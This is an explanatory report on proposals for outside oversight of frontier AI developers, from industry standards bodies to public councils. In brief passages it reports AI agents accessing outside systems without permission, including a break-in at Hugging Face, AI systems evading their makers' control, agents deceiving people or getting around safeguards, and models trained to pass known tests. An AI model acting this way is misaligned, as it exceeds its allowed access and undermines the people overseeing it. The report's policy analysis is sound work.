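# Should an outside council representing the public and the humanities oversee AI developers?

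## What is an external oversight council, and who oversees AI developers now?

An external oversight council is a standing body, outside a company's control, that reviews the company's decisions and issues either advice or binding rulings. This report is about councils for AI developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence models, and focuses on the few that train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In 2026 these few include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. One version of the council gives seats to lay members, who come from outside the industry, and to humanities scholars such as philosophers and historians.

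A council of this kind differs from existing bodies such as regulators. A regulator is a government agency that has powers under a statute and usually makes rules for a whole industry. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards. A council might also get its authority from a statute, but it examines particular decisions by one or a few developers, and its members need not be officials.

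An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard or keeps a promise. The auditor generally doesn't judge whether the standard is a good one, and the company under audit often pays the auditor. A board of directors takes a wider view. Under the corporate governance principles published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, the board is chiefly responsible for monitoring managers and achieving an adequate return for shareholders. Directors should also balance competing demands and exercise independent judgement, so a conscientious board may well consider the public interest, but nobody outside the company can make it do so solely because the public interest is at stake.

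An internal ethics committee deals with the subjects closest to a council's but is the least independent, since the company appoints its members, sets its remit and can close it down. A council can still be external if the company funds it or chooses its first members, as long as the company can't dismiss members or shut the council down when it dislikes a finding.

### Four levels of power

Two councils with identical members can differ completely in what they are able to do. Four levels of power cover most of the range:

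1. Advise. The council gives an opinion, and the developer may decline it.
2. Inspect. The council has a right to see models, test results and internal records, and to question staff. It may or may not have a right to publish what it finds.
3. Decide single cases. The council rules on a particular dispute, for instance whether a model should refuse a certain kind of request, and the developer must comply. General policy stays with the company.
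4. Block a release. The council can stop a model from reaching users, outright or until the developer meets conditions.

A council that can only advise or inspect leaves the final decision to the developer, while one that can rule on cases or block releases makes binding decisions. The higher levels of power do not necessarily include the lower ones. A council that could block a release but had no right to inspect would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to show it.

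To inspect AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step), a council would also need the full record of their steps, not just summaries. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to test agents, told the Associated Press that older methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake on the way, which an inspector will miss without that record.

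### The decisions at issue

The most visible decision an AI developer makes is whether to release a model. OpenAI made that decision itself when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Developers also decide what values a model follows. Some set these out in a model constitution, a document stating the values and rules they train the model to follow. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on how his company's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. Altman said "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology" and for the sake of people's agency. Reasonable people disagree about how much harm to tolerate in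 exchange for users' freedom, and at present each company decides this for its own users.

Developers also decide how fast to develop AI. Altman told CNBC in September that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues. This is probably the hardest of the decisions for outsiders to review, because a model that was never trained leaves nothing to examine.

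Finally, a developer decides who gets access to dangerous capabilities. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos because it could carry out cyberattacks, though a different chief executive might have chosen otherwise. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that many people consider the decision responsible but finds it troubling because it shows how much the public depends on the discretion of a few executives.

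### Who decides in December 2026

Company executives make most of these decisions, under boards with the duties described above. Industry produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to a Stanford University figure cited in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026), so governments and universities have few comparable models. Laws in some American states and in the European Union place some duties on developers, and three of the companies are planning their own standards body.

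The US federal government has nonetheless acted at the highest of the four levels. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department formally made the decision against Anthropic, but by Transformer's account it resulted from a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the government's own technical evaluations seem to have mattered little. The government can therefore block a model, at least on occasion, but no standing body does so on the basis of an inspection.

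Outside oversight got more political attention after the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed that their AI agents had accessed outside computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, President Donald Trump asked the companies in September to police themselves. Critics of his request cited the same incidents as reasons for stronger measures.

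The request took the form of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is a one-page voluntary document with four layers of control. First, each company monitors its models during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unintended access to outside systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

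The accord goes no further than the level of inspection by an outsider. The board committee may have the authority to stop a release, but it belongs to the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, and that the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. A developer can therefore expect to choose its own inspector and help write the test.

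Opinions of the accord are divided, and not only between industry and its critics. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it aims to balance regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows for its steps to become law later.

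After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It also reports that they stressed the need to develop standards for auditing their internal safety mechanisms, so they agreed to hire auditors before those standards were finished.

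The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, is responsible for the accord on the government's side. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. The group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By mid-October it had told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It must also give the president a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, which puts the deadline in February 2027. The Force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Crowell & Moring. This is the closest the federal arrangements come to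 public participation, but it doesn't give any of these groups a seat.

Austin points to Ferguson, whose agency opened an investigation into several of the signatories weeks before the signing and who now helps manage the government's relationship with them. She thinks this gives the administration leverage to approve the self-regulation it likes and threaten the companies over any coordination it dislikes, including an agreement to slow down. Nothing so far proves that officials have used the investigation this way, but the arrangement would allow it.

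The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a federal body, employs some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, in Transformer's assessment, but neither the companies nor the rest of the government has any legal obligation to heed them. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but left its work much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It has since taken its current name.

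The centre published its assessments of models until June 2026, when White House officials told it to stop while they implemented a new executive order on vetting models before release. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* links the instruction to officials who wanted to give security more weight, and reports that testing continued internally. Their concern has merit, since a public account of how well a model attacks computer networks could help people who would misuse it. But outsiders can no longer tell what the government has found, or whether anyone acted on it.

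By November the silence had lasted about five months. The Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and, according to two anonymous former officials, was informally reporting to a White House office. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a plan to place three senior staff under two White House officials, one of them Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. FedScoop's *Kratsios* covers a July 2025 panel discussion in which he argued that the centre's parent institute should write standards and leave the evaluations to industry. Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings in deference to the industry. Others expect proximity to the president to bring the centre prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's by the Associated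 Press figure and a sixth by Transformer's.

The UK's AI Security Institute also lacks direct regulatory powers. Yet Transformer observes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. A body that can only inspect may still have an effect if it has money, staff and a government that listens.

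Private evaluators provide some of the missing oversight. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and publishes findings. But Hatheway notes that METR needs the companies' permission to do this, and that the companies it works with also supply it with computing credits. Developers can limit an evaluator's access or skip the evaluation.

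### Oversight and representation

The case for a council with public and humanities seats claims that AI developers need outside oversight and that the overseers should represent the public and the humanities. Many people accept only the first claim. Hatheway, for example, wants a network of stably funded research institutes, housed at universities or nonprofits, that would test models before and after release and publish the results. Her institutes would look at privacy and the quality of public information as well as national security, but she asks for no public seats. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists similarly told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts.

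One can also reject both. According to Hindustan Times, Trump has promised never to stifle AI, and his adviser David Sacks has warned that overzealous testing, whoever does it, could slow deployment and hinder innovation.

Austin and Daly make the claim about representation. Austin objects that nobody elected the executives who make these choices, and wants any governing structure to be representative as well as transparent and accountable. Daly asks that the people who live with the results have a voice, including teachers deciding whether a tool belongs in a classroom and residents weighing a proposed data centre. Neither argument depends on outsiders being better than engineers at finding faults in a model, and neither establishes a need for humanities scholars.

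Transparency is a further demand, and it is easily confused with representation. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that officials and companies should explain these decisions in public. A council of experts could supply those explanations just as well as a council of citizens.

This distinction matters when interpreting the polls. Austin cites surveys in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow for safeguards, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed progress. These majorities favoured constraints from outside the companies, but the results don't show who respondents think should impose them.

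## Which bodies have been proposed, and what could they do?

Many of the 2026 proposals respond to the government's improvised restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models without any set rules or procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. By mid-July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a standing body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to models it judged too dangerous, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. They disagreed mainly about who should hold that authority.

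### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, modelled the body on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that US brokerage firms fund and that polices them under government supervision. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he had already proposed the idea in April and that Google adopted it in a policy paper in June.

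The body would decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks (standard tests of ability) updated as models improve. Startups and university groups with weaker models would have no obligations to it. Developers of frontier models would voluntarily submit each new model up to 30 days before release. Staff would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that involve national security. They would also look for signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

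Developers would help write the early tests. Hassabis wants the body to write its own tests later and keep them secret from the developers, since a company that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would apply to foreign models and to open models, which anyone can download and run. Hassabis gives no date for the change and doesn't say who would judge whether the tests work. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, saw the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

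Hassabis adds, in a single clause, that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. This is a much larger power than testing finished models before release, because a slowdown would affect models that don't exist yet and the plans of every company involved.

The board proposed in the essay would include independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source community. Hassabis told Axios that the board would have an independent majority and include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, alongside members from industry and government. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need to compete with developers for staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

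### How FINRA works, and what an AI version would need

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, and its rules legally bind them. The SEC can delete or rewrite any of those rules, and a firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Thomas points out that Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

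FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. "Public" here means independent, which FINRA defines as having no material business relationship with a member firm. The definition doesn't require these governors to represent the public, so a retired banker could qualify as easily as a teacher.

Thomas tries to supply the institutional details, most of which Hassabis left open. Thomas would require any developer with a model trained on at least 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of the total arithmetic used in training, to join. Only a handful of models meet that threshold. The government supervisor would update it, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to their own advantage. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but would get no vote.

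Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All the member developers would elect the industry governors together, so no company would have a seat of its own. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups on the board, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

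Thomas also disagrees with Hassabis about what kind of person should sit on the board. The board would approve rules and settle disputes, while technical staff would write the rules and run the tests. He therefore thinks governors need judgement and experience of adversarial oversight more than scientific distinction, and says they should be closer to activist investors than eminent academics. This reasoning would allow people from outside computing to serve, though Thomas still considers fluency in AI essential.

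His body's examiners could audit how a developer selects data, trains a model and monitors it after release. Models that a company uses only internally would also have to pass safety tests, which matters because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research long before selling it. The body could order extra testing or stricter monitoring for lesser problems. The supervisor would handle major violations, for which the penalty might be a heavy fine or the suspension of a model already in use.

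Thomas proposes to fund the organisation through a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. A statute would set upper and lower limits for the levy. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same freedom to hire and the same industry money, but argues that it never has, whereas it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organisations with both.

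### From a federal plan to the Standards Authority

Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The idea already had wide support in the industry, and Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it. Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions".

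Federal oversight then dropped out of the plan. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

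According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies originally wanted a federal supervisor, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The working group considered several well-known people for chief executive. Stan relayed the report without independently verifying it, and the Authority's enforcement powers remained unspecified.

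According to public reporting, the Authority was still only a plan in early December 2026. Its founders promised the White House that they would hire auditors, so they may do that before the Authority exists to certify them.

Without a statute, the Authority could bind only the companies that agreed to obey it, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Some companies may well stay out. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote on his blog that "the dispute is over who writes them".

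### Would companies shape their own overseer?

Critics of the FINRA model fear capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. FINRA's record gives them some evidence. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

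The most specific evidence comes from SLCG Economic Consulting. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", which would warn investors away, but it labeled none in the first year. SLCG searched public records of complaints and regulatory actions and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it isn't disinterested, and a new power may take time to use. Even so, labeling no firms in a year suggests that FINRA wasn't enforcing the rule vigorously.

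An AI version of FINRA could be more vulnerable to pressure from its funders than FINRA is. Thousands of brokerages contribute to FINRA, so no single one can do it much damage by objecting. A body funded directly by three or four developers would have to worry about losing any one of them.

Thomas gives the supporters' main reply, which is that every form of regulation can be captured, but a self-regulatory organisation has unusually good defences if its designers use them. Independent governors hold the majority, and the levy keeps developers from controlling the money. The supervisor can demand a rule by a deadline, write its own if the response is inadequate, and sanction the organisation for failing to enforce the rules. Thomas also expects rivalry between developers to help. A given rule costs some of them more than others, so at least one company will usually want it enforced.

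The argument from rivalry is persuasive for rules that affect some members more than others. Rivalry gives less protection where members share an interest, such as in easier tests for everyone or in rules that a new competitor couldn't afford to follow. Protection then depends on the independent governors and the supervisor. The Authority that the three companies are planning would have no government supervisor, so Thomas's reply supports his own design much better than theirs.

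Trump's adviser David Sacks attacked the idea from the other direction. In July he saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn. By August he was calling it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him. Sacks said that the word "self" hid a new regulator that would answer to the government and approve models before release. He expected long delays, an advantage for China and eventual regulatory capture. Removing the government from the plan would address part of his complaint, but it would worsen the problem the critics first raised.

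### Amodei's power to block and his embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would give the government itself the power to stop a model. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI system, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

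Amodei confines this power to the four risks and asks for protections against political favouritism, so that the government couldn't, for example, block a model for its political opinions. He would leave other harms to other laws. Anthropic's summary of its framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would leave states free to regulate areas such as child safety and consumer protection.

The proposal doesn't necessarily require a large new agency. Amodei says that either a government body or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing. In Anthropic's summary, each developer would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If developers choose and pay these evaluators, industry money is again a problem, though a milder one, because an evaluator known for being strict might lose customers. Government inspections would then have to identify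 evaluators that are too lenient.

Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He outlines legislation that would require developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block training as well as releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

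He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-like access", a phrase quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. They might learn which safety concerns the staff raised and why managers dismissed them, which an evaluator who gets a finished model 30 days before launch can't see. Embedded evaluators could inspect but not stop anything themselves, so their influence would depend on whether they could report freely to the government or the public. Working beside the same engineers every day could also make them reluctant to report problems.

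Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" as well. He thinks a large laboratory can absorb the fixed cost of audits and assessments, while companies that make many small custom models can't. Safety advocates answer that small models carry risks too, especially when users can download them and remove their safeguards. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, thinks Amodei asks for too little. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the technology first.

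On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Someone would have to judge that proof, and a council is one candidate.

Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed an AI Regulatory Commission, and Berkeley legal scholar Stavros Gadinis has proposed an independent standard-setter. American regulatory commissions normally enforce the rules they write, while a standard-setter usually needs another body to help enforce its standards. For example, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules for American companies, and the SEC makes listed companies follow them.

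### The model urged by members of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts but may decline its policy recommendations. Several Board members now urge AI developers to accept a similar arrangement. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor, and Ronaldo Lemos, a Brazilian lawyer, made the case in July 2026. Suzanne Nossel, who used to run the writers' organisation PEN America, followed in September with "Tying Tech to the Mast" in the online journal Just Security, and the Board published an open letter on 1 October.

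The comparison fits the proposal because a developer would limit its own freedom in advance, while it can still think calmly about what it might later be tempted to do. The model has four conditions.

The funding must be irrevocable, so that a company can't cut the council's budget after an unwelcome ruling. But this protection lasts only as long as the money does, and a council that needs a second grant in year five may become more cautious in year four.

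Members must serve fixed, staggered terms. Fixed terms prevent the company from dismissing a member over a single decision, and staggered terms prevent it from replacing a majority at once. Members who can be reappointed still have a reason to please whoever reappoints them.

The council must publish its reasons. Readers can then check whether it treats similar cases alike, and if a company rejects its advice, they can see the argument the company rejected. An AI council would sometimes need to withhold details, because a full explanation of why a model is dangerous could help somebody misuse it.

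It must also be clear in advance which of a council's decisions are binding and which are only advice. If the developer could decide this afterwards, none of the decisions would bind it in practice. Settling this in advance also protects the developer, because it knows from the start how much control it is giving up.

These conditions secure a council's independence, but none gives it a right to inspect. This may matter less for social media, because much of the evidence in a dispute about a post is the post itself. The evidence about a frontier model is in test results and training records that the developer holds. Meta can also restore a post it wrongly removed, whereas a developer can't recall copies of an open model it has published. An AI council of this kind would therefore need access to records, and it would need to make some decisions before a model's release.

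Of the proposed bodies, this one most resembles the council this report is about. It needs no legislation, so a developer could create it next month. But without legislation, the companies that most need a council can choose not to set one up.

### An international agency

On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan noted. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. The agency's membership, budget and powers are harder to document than its political support.

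LaForge and Orr suggest more concretely how countries without frontier developers could gain influence. Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could join European Union members in allowing a model into their combined markets only after mandatory tests before release and independent audits. A company that refused these checks would lose many customers. The countries could also pool money for research institutions and share testing facilities.

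Hassabis's plan also depends on controlling access to a market, in this case the American one. Kahn compares this to drug safety, where many countries rely on the judgement of the US Food and Drug Administration. He also points out that no scheme based on market access can put pressure on a government that develops a powerful model for its own military, because that government doesn't need to sell the model.

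The agreement governments have reached is looser. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Finland, Norway, France, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Canada signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The declaration creates no agency, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

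### The proposals compared

The table covers the proposals whose design is public in at least some detail.

| Proposal | Who would sit | Who would pay | What it could examine | What it could stop | Seats reserved for the public or the humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body (Hassabis) | Independent technical experts in the majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Mostly industry | Frontier models up to 30 days before release | US deployment, once the tests are mandatory | None |
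| Supervised self-regulator (Thomas) | Independent majority, plus governors elected by developers | Levy on suppliers of computing power | Data selection, training, internal models and monitoring after release | Deployment of models that fail; the supervisor could suspend released ones | None, though civil society may help choose the first independent governors |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan) | Not announced | Industry, if it follows FINRA | Would set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not set out | None reported |
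| Government power to block (Amodei) | Government officials, relying on public or authorised private evaluators | Developers, where they engage the evaluators | Four areas of risk, and internal work through embedded evaluators | Releases, and training in the November version | None reported |
| Oversight Board model (Yoshino and Lemos, Nossel) | Members on fixed, staggered terms | The developer, irrevocably | Depends on the access the developer grants | Whatever the developer has agreed to treat as binding | None among the four conditions |
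| Market-access rules (LaForge and Orr, in PYMNTS) | Governments | Governments, by pooling resources | Results of mandatory tests and independent audits | Access to their combined markets | None reported |

No proposal in the table reserves a seat for the public or for humanities scholars. Thomas's comes closest, but it gives civil society only a possible role in selecting the first independent governors. Proposals for councils chosen by lot do start from the public, but they come from a different tradition.

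People from these groups could still be appointed. Yoshino and Nossel joined Meta's Oversight Board from law and literature. But an appointing committee can leave out any group without a reserved seat, and a body with a technical remit will probably look for technical people first.

The omission is most striking in Hassabis's case. His essay ends by asking what values people want to live by and what will give their lives meaning, and he writes that these questions "should not be left to technologists alone". He repeated the point on 4 December at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented a set of principles for AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Yet he treats these questions as a later stage, after the technical problems, and his standards body deals only with the technical stage.

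That division would justify a board of experts if testing could be kept separate from value judgments, but a body that can block a release has to do both. Experts are the right people to measure how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen. The body must also decide how much help is too much, and whether the danger outweighs what the same model could do for medical research, which can't be settled by measurement alone.

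## Why should people outside the companies have a say?

Most designers of oversight bodies would leave judgements about acceptable danger to experts. People who want the public involved rely mainly on five arguments. A reader can accept some of these arguments and reject others, and not all of them support the same kind of institution.

### Those who bear a risk should share in deciding on it

People should have some influence over decisions that put them at risk. Releasing a frontier model puts people outside the company at risk, so they should have some influence over the release.

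This argument rests on the affected-interests principle, also called the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its modern form. He held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. Many later theorists extend the principle to companies, and *The Right to AI* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that influence who gets a loan, what political content people see and who gets into university.

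Anthropic had to decide whether to release Mythos, a model capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Its staff, shareholders and prospective customers have a stake in that decision. Criminals could use the model against a hospital, so the hospital and its patients also have a stake, though most of those patients may never have heard of Anthropic. Hospitals in Kenya and Brazil may run the same software, so the decision could affect people there too. Withholding the model also affects people, because the hospital's security staff could have used it to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker did.

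Nobody knows which hospital the criminals will choose, so if only the people the release actually harms deserve a say, nobody can identify them until it is too late to ask. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, point out that a complete version of the principle has to specify whether it covers people a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. If possible effects count, the group includes practically everyone who depends on a computer. The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepts this result and argues that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them.

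But a principle that includes everyone can't help anyone choose a council's members. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's broad version is the only coherent one, and that it defeats the principle's original purpose of determining who belongs in a democratic unit. Dahl had noticed the difficulty himself, recalling a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that people in his country should vote in US elections because they live with the consequences.

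Defenders of the principle reply that some interests count for more than others. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* limits the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination, and Fung and Gray discuss giving people influence in proportion to their stake. A patient whose operation might be cancelled would then have more say than someone who loses access to a shopping website for an afternoon. People can also have a weaker form of influence than a vote, for example through a law requiring the company to study how a release would affect outsiders. These limits make the principle workable, but they also make it a weaker argument for a council, because a company could do such a study without giving anyone a seat.

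### Companies judge their own products

A developer earns money by releasing a model and loses ground to rivals by waiting. People tend to judge leniently when a strict judgement would cost them money. Someone with nothing to gain from the release should therefore review the decision.

A defender of the companies could answer that harmful products cost them money too, and that developers have shown restraint. Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI halted a rollout in September 2026, although both could have earned revenue by going ahead. Outside reviewers have incentives too. METR, for example, receives computing credits from companies whose models it tests.

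These cases show that executives can resist commercial pressure, but not how often they give in to it, since outsiders rarely hear about warnings that managers overruled. Concern for reputation also protects customers better than it protects other people, such as hospital patients, who can't punish a developer by cancelling a subscription. Some executives seem to doubt that restraint can survive competition. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) notes that leaders of frontier developers have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

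This is probably the strongest of the five arguments, but it shows only that oversight needs to be independent. An auditor with protected funding would meet that need without involving the public.

### A few executives hold power of a public kind

People who hold power over a large population should answer to that population, especially if its members can't easily avoid the effects of that power. The executives of a few AI developers hold such power, and no electorate can remove them. They should therefore answer to people outside their companies.

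*Democratising AI* (2023) quotes Sam Altman as wanting the benefits of, access to and governance of artificial general intelligence to be "widely and fairly shared". The paper treats access and governance as separate matters. A company can let everyone use a model without giving anyone else a say in how it works. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that the public should help decide on infrastructure, objectives and design, as well as supply data.

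But AI executives don't govern anyone in the ordinary sense, because they can't tax or imprison people. Fung and Gray explain that since Locke and Rousseau, a central justification for citizens' political rights has been that governments coerce their subjects. Carmakers and newspaper owners also affect millions of people, and most democracies rely on law and competition to restrain them.

Sean Gray replies, in his own contribution to the book he edited with Fung, that people should have democratic influence over those with power over their vital interests, and that this influence should protect them from domination. On this view, a company can owe people a say even if it never gives them orders. The option of switching to a competitor doesn't fully answer Gray, because it helps a user who dislikes one model but not a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack.

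Gray's view supports accountability, but it creates a problem for a council whose members nobody elected either. Moving a decision from five chief executives to 15 appointees would spread the power without making it answerable to the public. Supporters therefore need a convincing way to select members and some way to remove those who abuse their position.

### The choices are about values

Developers must decide what counts as harm and how much of it to accept for the sake of users' freedom. Technical training gives no one special authority on these questions, so engineers and their managers shouldn't settle them alone.

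Publix, a German centre for journalism, similarly argues that good collective decisions about AI need more than technical expertise, and that civil society should resist attempts to present corporate choices as purely technical.

But if engineers have no special authority on values, it isn't obvious who does. A council member from the general public seems only to add another opinion. Facts also affect how people apply their values. Someone who wrongly believes that a model's safeguards are hard to remove might approve a release they would otherwise oppose.

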